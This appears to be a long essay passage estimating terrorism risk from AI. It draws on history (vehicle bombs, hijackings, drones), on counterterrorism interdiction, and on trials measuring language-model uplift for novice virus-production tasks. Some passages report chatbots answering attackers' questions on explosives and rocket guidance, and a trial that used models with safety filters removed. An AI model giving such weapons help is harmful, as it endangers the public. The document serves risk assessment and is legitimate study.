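A vehicle can carry far more explosive than a person can, and attackers were using vehicle bombs before the car was invented. In 1800 royalists blew up a cart in a Paris street in an attempt to kill Napoleon, and in 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon killed 38 people on Wall Street. Jewish and Arab groups used lorry bombs in Palestine in the 1940s, but vehicle bombs became a standard weapon only in the 1970s and 1980s, when the IRA and then militants in Lebanon adopted them. Motor vehicles had been common for about half a century by then, so their introduction doesn't explain the timing.

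Vehicle bombs made attacks much deadlier. Two lorry bombs killed 299 American and French servicemen in Beirut in 1983, and one killed nearly 600 people in Mogadishu in 2017. Most vehicle bombs kill far fewer. *Resilience of German clinics in amok and terrorist situations* lists attacks on medical buildings between 1970 and 2017, using START's data. The 18 car bombs killed an average of 3.5 people and injured 12, while the 348 other bombings killed an average of 1.3 and injured 4. The sample is small and covers one kind of target, but it suggests that using a vehicle roughly triples the casualties.

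The number of car bombings has depended more on wars than on the technology. The Jamestown Foundation finds that suicide car bombings spiked in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. Individuals can use car bombs too. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh, with help from a friend, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. Although many people in the United States have trucks and grievances, very few have copied him.

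### Airliners

An airliner confines many people in one place. Someone blew one up over Indiana in 1933, killing all seven people on board, but political groups did not regularly target aircraft until 1968. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 300 aircraft worldwide. Most of these hijackings killed nobody, and many of the American hijackers only wanted to go to Cuba. In 1970 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked several airliners, took three to a desert airstrip in Jordan, released the passengers and blew up the empty planes. The group had training camps and other substantial infrastructure, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Age of Selfie Jihad*.

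Hijackings became much rarer after airports began screening passengers, and bombings became the main cause of deaths from attacks on airliners. A bomb killed 329 people on an Air India flight in 1985, and another killed 270 people aboard a Pan Am flight and on the ground in Scotland in 1988. Bombings killed many more people than hijackings, even though there were hundreds of hijacking attempts and few bombing attempts.

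Al-Qaeda first used airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001, 43 years after the Boeing 707 entered service. Rapoport calls that day the most destructive in the history of rebel terrorism (*The Four Waves of Rebel Terror and September 11*). The attacks killed an average of about 750 people per aircraft, far more than the worst earlier attack on an airliner.

The skill barrier had not fallen much before the September 11 attacks. Michael Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) describes how al-Qaeda first wanted two experienced fighters, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, as pilots. They struggled to rent a flat in California, learn English and learn to fly, and had to take lesser roles. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. Airliners and flying schools had been around for decades, and the new elements were a plan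 and a group of educated men willing to die for it.

### Instructions on the internet

Online bomb-making manuals are the closest precedent for what people fear from AI, because they made technical knowledge easy to get. Printed manuals had circulated for decades, but by around 2000 anyone with an internet connection could find one. Al-Qaeda soon had a strong reason to use them. Before 2001, according to FFI, Norway's defence research institute, supporters could travel to its Afghan training camps fairly easily. After al-Qaeda lost the camps, it increasingly urged followers to attack without training there first.

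Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argued that online manuals were of limited use to terrorists. He had spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. Like Ouagrham-Gormley in her work on biological weapons, he thought that documents could pass on technical knowledge but not practical skill. The doctors who tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 were far better educated than the petty criminals who bombed London in 2005, killing 56 people including themselves, but the doctors lacked the criminals' skill. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, and the Madrid train bombers of 2004 drew on experience of drug trafficking.

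Practice also puts plotters at risk because it may attract the attention of neighbours and police. But plotters who don't practise are more likely to make mistakes, which can also give them away. Free instructions don't remove this dilemma.

Kenney's examples show that practical knowledge matters, but a few cases don't show how much, and others point the other way. The man who tried to blow up a car in Times Square in 2010 had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, and his bomb failed. Prosecutors said the Boston Marathon bombers, who killed three people in 2013, had used instructions from al-Qaeda's online magazine. Manuals were apparently enough for some small bombs, but their effect on the total number of attacks is hard to find. Organisations that trained people in person carried out most of the deadliest bombings of the past 25 years.

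### Drones and printed guns

Al-Qaeda considered using drones as early as 2001, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, made the first recorded drone attack in 2006, sending three drones at Israel, which intercepted them all. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, finds no other attack until 2014. Easy-to-fly camera drones went on sale in about 2013, and Islamic State was using drones extensively by 2017. Haugstvedt counts 1,122 drone attacks by the end of 2023.

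A forecaster at the end of 2013 would have known of one attack in eight years, a rate that projects to 1.25 attacks over the next ten. There were 1,121, about 900 times as many. This is the clearest case of a historical rate failing to predict attacks after a tool became cheap and easy to use, and it supports the view that AI could make the historical record useless for forecasting.

The attacks killed few people on average, though. Haugstvedt found 494 deaths in the 623 attacks for which he had figures, an average of 0.79 per attack. Two of the attacks, on a military base in Yemen and a military college in Syria, killed a total of 200 people, and the attackers also used missiles in both. Without those two attacks, the average falls to about 0.5.

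Other counts differ, but none suggests that the typical drone attack is unusually deadly.

| Source | Period | Attacks | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugstvedt | 2006–2023 | 1,122 | 0.79 |
| Barten and Tin | 2016–2019 | 76 | 0.66 |
| Development Services Group | 2018–September 2024 | 810 | 1.6 |
| All terrorism, excluding attackers' deaths | 2019 | nearly 8,500 | 1.7 |

Barten and Tin (2022), in *A Counter-Terrorism Medicine Analysis of Drone Attacks*, took their cases from START's general database. They report 1.09 deaths per successful attack, but their table divides the deaths by all 76 attacks. The figures from Development Services Group, a research firm, include the wave of attacks after October 2023. The counts differ partly because much drone use is closer to warfare than to terrorism. Half of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data were on military targets.

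Most of the drone users were organised, and many had state backing. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 54% of the attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset. But adoption has since become much broader and faster. ACLED, which monitors armed conflict, counted 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). The defence ministry's figures rise even faster, from none to 61 to 333.

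Printed guns have had much less effect. An American activist published the first widely known design in 2013. The attacker who killed two people in the German city of Halle in 2019 carried several home-made guns, some with printed parts, that kept jamming. Rebels in Myanmar have also used printed guns. These designs lower a legal barrier more than a technical one, and the legal barrier is already low in many places where terrorists are most active. In the Sahel, for example, ordinary firearms are widely available and remain the most common weapon, according to *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel*.

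### Frequency, deaths and simpler weapons

Few of these tools changed both the number of attacks and the deaths in each.

| Tool | Time from availability to notable use | Number of attacks | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 13 years | Rose | Mostly low |
| Vehicle bomb | About 50 years after motor vehicles became common | Rose, mostly in wars | Rose about threefold in one sample, with hundreds killed at worst |
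| Airliner, hijacked | About 35 years | Rose sharply, then fell | Mostly none |
| Airliner, as a weapon | 43 years after the Boeing 707 | Four on one day | About 750 |
| Online instructions | A few years | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drones | About 3 years after easy-to-fly models | Rose several hundredfold | Below average |
| Printed guns | 6 years | A handful | Low |

The vehicle bomb and the airliner made it possible to kill hundreds of people at once, but both had been available for decades before terrorists regularly used them that way. The newer tools spread faster but killed fewer people per attack. An estimator who used these technologies as a reference class for AI would expect more attempts fairly soon, but would be less sure of a rise in attacks that kill thousands.

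Attacks with a new tool may also replace attacks with an old one. The Global Terrorism Index, an annual ranking of countries, recorded 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, down 28%, and 2,944 incidents, down 22%. NDTV Profit's *Pakistan Tops Global Terrorism Index 2026 As Global Deaths Fall* (2026) describes these as the lowest levels since 2007. Drones, manuals and printed guns were easier to get in 2025 than in 2007. However, the index may leave out many drone attacks in wars, so it doesn't show that drones are harmless.

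Attackers also move to simpler weapons. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* (Alruqi, 2026) counts 2,616 attacks with knives, machetes and similar weapons between 1970 and 2020. They averaged 163 a year from 2014 to 2020, up from 38 a year from 1998 to 2013. Lone attackers carried out only 93 of the 1,144 attacks in the later period, though START's database probably undercounts them. Knives had not become easier to get, so the rate rose fourfold without any fall in the capability barrier. Imitation and Islamic State's calls for supporters to use whatever they had are more likely causes, though changes in how START collected data may account for some of the rise.

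The median knife attack in this database had one victim, but the mean was about four deaths, several times higher than for drones. Much of that mean comes from massacres in Rwanda and Algeria, where groups killed people who could not get away. In 2016 one man with a rented lorry killed 86 people in Nice. Neither kind of attack required much skill. People who want to kill dozens have long had ways to do it, and few have tried. This suggests that intent matters more than skill up to roughly that scale. It is weaker evidence about attacks that kill thousands, for which simple weapons are not enough.

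### Problems with the comparison

Historians study the inventions that mattered, which makes new technology look more dangerous than it usually is. Cronin says that she asked why two lethal technologies had an outsized effect, rather than examining a random sample, though she also explains why the explosives ballistite, guncotton and gelignite didn't catch on as dynamite did. The table has the same bias, since each tool was included because somebody worried about it.

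Nobody has listed every invention that made some kind of attack easier, so the share that greatly raised the number of people an attacker could kill is unknown. Suppose there have been thirty such inventions since 1867, and historians wrote about only six, including the vehicle bomb and the airliner. If only those two greatly raised the number, the share would be 33% of the six but 7% of all thirty. *International terrorism in the world-system* makes a related objection, that Rapoport names technology as one trigger among several without a common framework for all of them. If that is right, it is hard to say how much of any wave of terrorism to credit to its weapon.

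A second problem, which works in the other direction, is that none of these tools spreads by itself as a contagious agent does. Even a complete list of past inventions would therefore be little help in estimating how many people might die if AI helped somebody start an epidemic, though it would still be useful for estimating how quickly attackers adopt a new tool.

The most important difference is that an AI system can answer questions, unlike a manual. Some of the practical knowledge in Kenney's examples, such as how to rent a flat in a foreign country, is now easy to get from a chatbot. But it is still hard to get actual practice that way, and practising carries a risk of discovery.

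Online human coaches are a closer precedent for AI misuse. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes how Islamic State's "virtual plotters" used the internet to recruit sympathisers abroad, help them choose targets and give them technical advice. Police arrested a high proportion of their early recruits, but the coaches improved. Even so, well-known attacks linked to them were small, such as the murder of a priest in Normandy in 2016 by two men with knives. A Sydney cell that Islamic State directed remotely in 2017 worked on two ambitious plots but killed nobody. By contrast, the Paris attackers of 2015, several of whom had trained in Syria, killed more than 120 people. Remote advice has not matched in-person training so far, but the groups may have differed in ability from the start, so the type of training is only one possible explanation.

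Coaches are also scarce. In a case from Cronin's book, an Islamic State recruiter spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. An AI system can talk to many people at once, and it may know more about the technical work than a militant does. Past cases of remote coaching may therefore be a fair guide to what advice does for one person, but they don't show how many people could get it from an AI system.

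Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues also suggest a reason not to take comfort from early failures. They think violent groups tend to adopt a technology in four stages. A group first does badly with it, then benefits as companies improve the product for ordinary customers, then succeeds much more often, and finally faces countermeasures from governments and companies. Hezbollah's three lost drones in 2006 fit the first stage, and Islamic State's 2017 campaign fits the third. They describe this as a frequent pattern rather than a law, and they illustrate it with two technologies that groups did eventually master, so their account has the same bias as the other histories.

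AI developers are improving their products for ordinary customers much faster than drone makers did. Chatbots have been widely available since late 2022, about as long as easy-to-fly drones had been on sale when Islamic State began using them heavily. If terrorists adopted AI as slowly as they adopted dynamite, they would begin using it in about 2035.

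## How counterterrorism and defence shape the observed rate

Governments respond to new weapons, and their responses affect every count of attacks. A database of attacks covers only the attempts that police, airport screeners and informants failed to stop. A low count may mean that few people try, that attacks are difficult, or that the authorities are good at stopping them.

Suppose 50 groups a year plan an attack and the authorities stop 80% of them, so ten attacks take place. If the authorities stop only 60%, there will be 20 attacks, even though no more people want to attack and nobody has become more skilled. An estimator who sees only the attacks might conclude that the threat had doubled.

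The effect of a twenty-point fall depends on the starting rate.

| Interdiction rate | Plots that get through | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 50%, then 70% | 1.4 times as many |
| Falls from 80% to 60% | 20%, then 40% | Twice as many |
| Falls from 95% to 75% | 5%, then 25% | Five times as many |

A low number of attacks is least reassuring where the police are best at preventing them, because a modest decline in their performance could increase that number several times over.

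### Passenger screening and hijackings

In early 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors and posting police at the checkpoints. The economist William Landes estimated that without screening and a higher chance of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place (described in Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*). On his figures, these two changes prevented roughly 80% to 85% of hijackings.

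Dugan and colleagues studied hijackings worldwide, with especially full information on 828 attempts before 1986. New attempts became less frequent after the 1973 measures, and the estimated chance of success on flights from the United States fell from 30% to 5%. They found no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists, but they had few such cases, only five on flights from the United States, and could easily have missed a modest effect. A real difference is plausible, though, because many hijackers of the time wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and such people are probably easier to deter than someone who expects to die. A defence that stops most offenders may therefore do much less against the few who want to kill on a large scale.

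Terrorists can also switch to another kind of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that these other attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

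This is hard to reconcile with the finding that screening did not affect terrorist hijackings, since terrorists who kept hijacking aircraft had no need to replace hijackings with other attacks. The two teams may have counted different incidents as terrorism.

CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Justice Department assessment, summarises a review that combined five studies. Airport security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades as Enders and Sandler, so they are probably not independent. The reviewers found no recent evaluations of the measures that airports adopted after 2001. A Public Safety Canada summary notes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism in general.

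Even complete substitution can save many lives if the new method is less deadly. A would-be attacker who gives up on a virus and buys a gun may still kill people, but probably not thousands. Attackers could also switch to deadlier methods if AI made biological attacks easier while defences against bombs and guns stayed strong.

### Counting foiled plots

Researchers can correct part of the problem by counting plots as well as attacks. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) describes a dataset that Norway's defence research institute built over nearly two decades. Counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of total jihadist activity in Western Europe. If every recorded plot had gone ahead, there would have been about 2.4 times as many attacks.

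This average hides a difference between large and small plots. Networks kept planning large attacks, but the authorities foiled them, so the attacks that were launched suggest a trend towards small attacks by individuals. If the police stopped 90% of large plots, for example, a complete failure of policing would increase large attacks tenfold. The figure of 2.4 also leaves out people whom the police deterred from plotting.

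In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call the tendency of plots to collapse, because of the police or for other reasons, "plot attrition". They found that common methods of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. An analyst therefore can't safely estimate the number of attempts by dividing the number of attacks by a single average for the share of plots that become attacks.

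Several researchers have collected similar cases for the United States. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied unsuccessful attacks for lessons about intelligence. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in selected allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

These researchers distinguish plots that failed from plots that the authorities foiled, and an estimate of AI risk needs the same distinction. A bomb that doesn't go off usually points to a lack of skill, which better advice might fix, but such advice would not have helped a plotter whom a friend had already reported to the police. The distinction is not always clear, and Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) warns that even success and failure can be hard to tell apart.

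### How long attackers go undetected

Lone attackers seem harder to catch than groups because they have nobody to betray them. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015) reported in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* that group members were arrested an average of 370 days after their first known preparation, compared with more than 1,900 days for lone attackers.

Brent Smith and another team later concluded that this relationship was spurious. Their study, *The Longevity of American Terrorists* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), analysed 346 people whom prosecutors had linked to attacks or planned attacks. About 36% of both lone attackers and group members were arrested within six months, and about a quarter of each avoided arrest for more than three years. The sample had only 22 lone attackers, so it can't rule out a moderate difference, but it doesn't support a fivefold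 one. With so few people, one man like the Unabomber, who avoided arrest for nearly 18 years, could also raise the average by hundreds of days.

The rules for FBI investigations had a much stronger association with the time to arrest. Attorneys general rewrote these rules several times, and the later versions generally gave investigators more freedom.

| When the person's first known activity took place | People | Median days to arrest |
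|---|---|---|
| 1976–1982 | 22 | 2,888 |
| 1983–2000 | 244 | 548 |
| 2001–2005 | 37 | 338 |
| 2006–2015 | 39 | 99 |

The last figure is probably too low, because the data stop in 2015 and leave out anyone who started late and was still at large then. The mix of terrorists also changed, and some of those who lasted longest in the early years had escaped abroad. But if even half of the decline is due to better detection, an interdiction rate from the 1970s would be a poor guide to the 2010s.

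People who planned sophisticated attacks did not last as long. Of those linked to the least sophisticated attacks, 54% lasted more than three years, compared with 16% of those linked to the most sophisticated. People who held more meetings and did more preparation also tended to be arrested earlier. This is encouraging about the risk from biological weapons, which take a lot of preparation. But 9 of the 21 people with postgraduate education (43%) lasted more than three years, compared with 20 of the 102 (20%) who had at most finished high school. Both patterns could apply to a biologist who turned to terrorism, and the sample is too small to show which would matter more.

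Detection also depends on whom the authorities are watching. Professional Security's *Lone actor terror study* reports research by RUSI, a British defence think tank, which found that intelligence work led to the capture of 88% of lone attackers with religious motives. RUSI warned, however, that far-right extremists might go unnoticed. The share of jihadist plots that authorities stop could therefore be too high an estimate of their chance of stopping a laboratory worker with a private grudge.

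### Plots that were never serious

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have argued that many of the plots foiled in the United States were never serious threats. They say the plotters were often incompetent, and some would have made no progress without the informants who befriended them. In *American jihadi terrorism*, Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues describe a similar complaint from civil liberties groups, who suggest that people who plot alongside informants and undercover agents may be quite unlike real terrorists.

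If the sceptics are right, published interdiction rates are too high. Suppose the police foil eight of ten plots, but half of those eight would have collapsed anyway. The police then prevented four of six attacks, or 67% instead of 80%. Without any policing there would have been three times as many attacks, rather than five times as many.

The sceptics' argument is a strong criticism of past counterterrorism spending, but it is less reassuring for estimates of AI misuse. Some plotters are harmless because they lack serious intent and others because they lack skill, and AI advice could make the second group dangerous. Estimators therefore shouldn't discard all the hopeless cases. After removing plotters whose intent came mostly from an informant's encouragement, they can use the rest as some of the best evidence of how many people have the intent but not the skill.

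### Defences that AI could weaken or strengthen

AI could weaken defences that depend on people noticing plotters because, as Kempkey and colleagues point out, a plotter can get advice from it without exposing the plot to anyone else. In the 2015 data, groups averaged 8.4 recorded preparatory acts per incident, many of them meetings, while lone attackers averaged 2.5. The difference gives some idea of how much evidence the police could lose.

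Faster work would also give the police less time to discover a plot. Suppose they are equally likely to discover a plot in each week that it lasts, and that they stop 80% of plots that take a year. If AI cut the work to six months, they would stop only 55%, and 2.2 times as many attacks would go ahead. In reality the chance of discovery is probably higher when plotters buy materials or travel, so AI would matter less if it shortened only the reading and planning.

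Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, noted that the longer plots last, the more are under way at any time. If AI shortened plots, investigators would therefore find fewer in progress, even if just as many people started them.

AI could also strengthen some defences, since a company can read what people write to its chatbot. This doesn't help if the company doesn't monitor its users or has published the model for others to run on their own computers.

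### Reports from AI companies

Two cases in the autumn of 2026 show how this kind of detection works. In Hungary, according to the news site 444, a 16-year-old boy from Győr had written to a chatbot about violent attacks on groups and individuals and about suitable weapons. The American company that ran the chatbot told the FBI, which alerted the Hungarian police in mid-September. They arrested him at home, seized his phone and computer, and questioned him as a suspect on a charge of threatening an act of terrorism. He was reportedly free while the case continued.

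The second case came in October, when Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Sydney after Interpol flagged his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Singh (2026) reports in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* that he allegedly said he would shoot children at a childcare centre. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the court released him. His lawyer said the words had no weight behind them and were an outburst under stress, after the man had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. The court kept the man in custody for a mental health assessment.

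These cases show that something typed to a chatbot can lead to an arrest in another country, and at least in Hungary, an AI company started the process. But they don't show that anyone prevented an attack. Both charges concerned threats, and when the reports appeared, neither suspect's intentions had been tested at trial. One of the suspects was a 16-year-old boy. Neither case involved a biological or chemical weapon, and someone who announces a shooting is probably easier to notice than someone who asks technical questions that a student might also ask.

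We also can't tell from two arrests how many dangerous users the companies miss or how many harmless ones they report. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. If its system flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, it will flag about 1,090 people. Only about 8% of them will be dangerous, and the police would still have to work out which ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a system searches a huge population for a few people.

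Such referrals also make future data harder to interpret. If researchers record them as foiled plots, the number of recorded plots will rise because companies have started reading messages, even if no more people are planning attacks. An estimator would need figures from the companies to separate this effect from any real increase in attempts due to AI.

### What the old rate takes for granted

Using the historical rate as a prior assumes that future defences will be about as good as past ones, so it assumes that governments keep paying for them, police stay alert and screening continues. This is reasonable in some respects, since Brookings observes that governments have not found it easy to roll back measures adopted in a crisis. But the FBI data suggest that detection can change several-fold within a few decades. A long quiet period may also persuade governments that they can spend less,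 even though it is weak evidence of safety.

Defences may also improve in response to attacks. American airports introduced metal detectors only after the wave of hijackings that began in 1968. If AI caused many small, failed attempts, the authorities might learn from them and bring the rate back down. They would have much less chance to learn if the first visible sign were an epidemic.

The historical record also does not reflect the effect of newer defences, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Righetti lists among current defences. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large manufacturers already do this voluntarily, but smaller ones may not, and a voluntary system depends on every company being willing to pay for it.

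Governments had not made screening a general legal duty by the end of 2025. In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, which put pressure on manufacturers through their customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Members of Congress had introduced bills to make screening compulsory, but none had become law. Britain had issued voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve.

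Better screening could therefore make the historical rate too high a prior, and weaker policing could make it too low. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold. To cancel that rise, a defence would need to stop about 86% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it stopped half of them, the risk would still be three and a half times the baseline.

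## What AI has changed so far

Righetti's sevenfold rise is based on a hypothetical trial in which science graduates gained ten percentage points from AI. In the summer of 2025 he helped run a real trial, in which 4 of 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

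### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After the participants took a four-hour course in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the strongest models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other could use the internet, but with every known AI tool blocked.

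Participants in both groups had a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

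AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and they got there about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that favourable about 6% of the time. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. (These are not 21 separate confirmations, because the same people went through the steps in order.)

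### What the result rules out

Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, but very hard to reconcile with a fivefold gain.

The trial was designed for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

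A model chosen after the trial combined all five tasks to get more out of the data. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%.

The ten-point gain that Righetti imagined is close to the limit of what the trial can rule out. Calculated directly from the counts, the difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7, which excludes a ten-point gain. But 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% is about 17%, a gain of nearly eleven points, so by that calculation a ten-point gain would fall just inside the range.

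The ratios can also be entered directly into Righetti's model, with intent unchanged and the rounded inputs that give a baseline of 0.16% a year.

| Change in laboratory success | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| 1.42 times, for everyone without a PhD | 0.18% |
| 2.62 times, for everyone without a PhD | 0.23% |
| 2.62 times, for PhDs as well | 0.42% |
| 11 times, for graduates only (Righetti's imagined trial) | 0.47% |

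If AI helps only novices, and only as much as the trial suggests, the risk barely increases, because most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs. The fourth row is a guess, since the trial included no PhDs.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so the internet group's 6.6% is much too high an estimate of a real novice's chance of success. Nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with these steps than with the tasks tested.

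### Why written tests show more

In a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3. Their results at the bench were surprising partly because the models had scored so well on written tests.

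In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (February 2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

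The experts behind those figures had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Ten people without a science background answered most of the question sets, each sometimes with AI and sometimes without. On several sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so a random guess had between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. When one group scores that low, a moderate gain in points becomes a large ratio. For example, going from 5% to 20% is a fourfold gain, but four in five answers are still wrong.

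Even so, the bottom of this interval is just above the top of the one for the bench, and both groups of novices used models from about the same period, so the gap is probably real. Several things could explain it.

A written test supplies the question, usually in an expert's vocabulary, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. In the written study, too, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that people were not using them as well as they could have.

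Some things are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think it less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

Laboratory work is also sequential, so one failed task spoils the whole process, whereas a test score can stay high despite a bad answer on one topic in ten. The DNA task was one of the hardest here, and the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for it.

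This does not fit the simplest account of tacit knowledge, in which AI can supply facts but not hands-on skill. Growing cells depends on practice and a trained eye, and the organisers had expected it to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seems to have helped most there. The DNA task depended more on information, yet AI did not raise the number of people who finished it. A better model might avoid the errors AI made on the DNA task, so the trial may be least informative about current models on that task, which was the one that held people back.

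### Models since the trial

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and no second large bench trial seems to have tested newer ones. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case with frontier models.

Developers have become less confident that their models pose little biological risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests of its 2025 models showed they were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Those models included Claude Opus 4, which the trial's participants used. Anthropic writes that "we cannot make that same assurance" about today's models.

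The 2026 system cards support that caution, but mostly with evidence from written tasks, such as GPT-6 Astra's virology score. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, and no plan was fully workable.

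That trial tested people closer to the group that accounts for most of the risk in Righetti's baseline. If the same ratio, about 1.7, applied to PhDs' success in the laboratory, his estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.24%. Nobody has tested whether it does. The novice studies suggest the effect would be smaller in the laboratory than on paper, but biologists can recognise wrong answers more easily than novices can.

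### Attackers who have used chatbots

Terrorists and other attackers are using AI. In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, counted at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America involving generative AI since the start of 2025, or about six a year (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). Small Wars Journal (2025) found that plotters in its database had used AI to learn, to picture the attack and to refine their tactics.

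A count of AI-assisted plots is weak evidence of what AI has changed. If half the population uses chatbots, about half of all plotters will probably use them too, just as nearly all plotters now use phones. DW reported in July 2026 that AI-assisted attacks and plots rose during 2025, but that could have happened without any additional attacks. Judging AI's effect requires asking, for each case, what the attacker would have done without it.

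| Case | What AI contributed | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Car explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | Answers to questions about explosives | Probably not. The attacker was a serving special forces soldier, and only he died |
| Bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Answers to questions about explosives | Unclear. Prosecutors said he also had a human helper, and only he died |
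| Teenager arrested in Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged use in planning a school attack | No attack took place |
| Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, since 2023 | Advice on weapons, tactics and security | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Weapons developers in northern Yemen, 2026 | Guidance software for a rocket | Probably sped up the work, which reached a field test |
| Five biological research projects, 2026 | Planning, analysis and writing | Some saved time, with no evidence of intent to harm |

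In the Hungarian and Australian arrests described earlier, the chatbot mattered because its records reached the police, not because of any advice it gave.

The Palm Springs bomber thought that human life should not continue, so he was one of the few attackers whose beliefs could justify causing an epidemic. He had access to a chatbot, but he used a bomb. Although one case proves very little, it shows that someone with both the motive and a chatbot will not necessarily attempt a biological attack.

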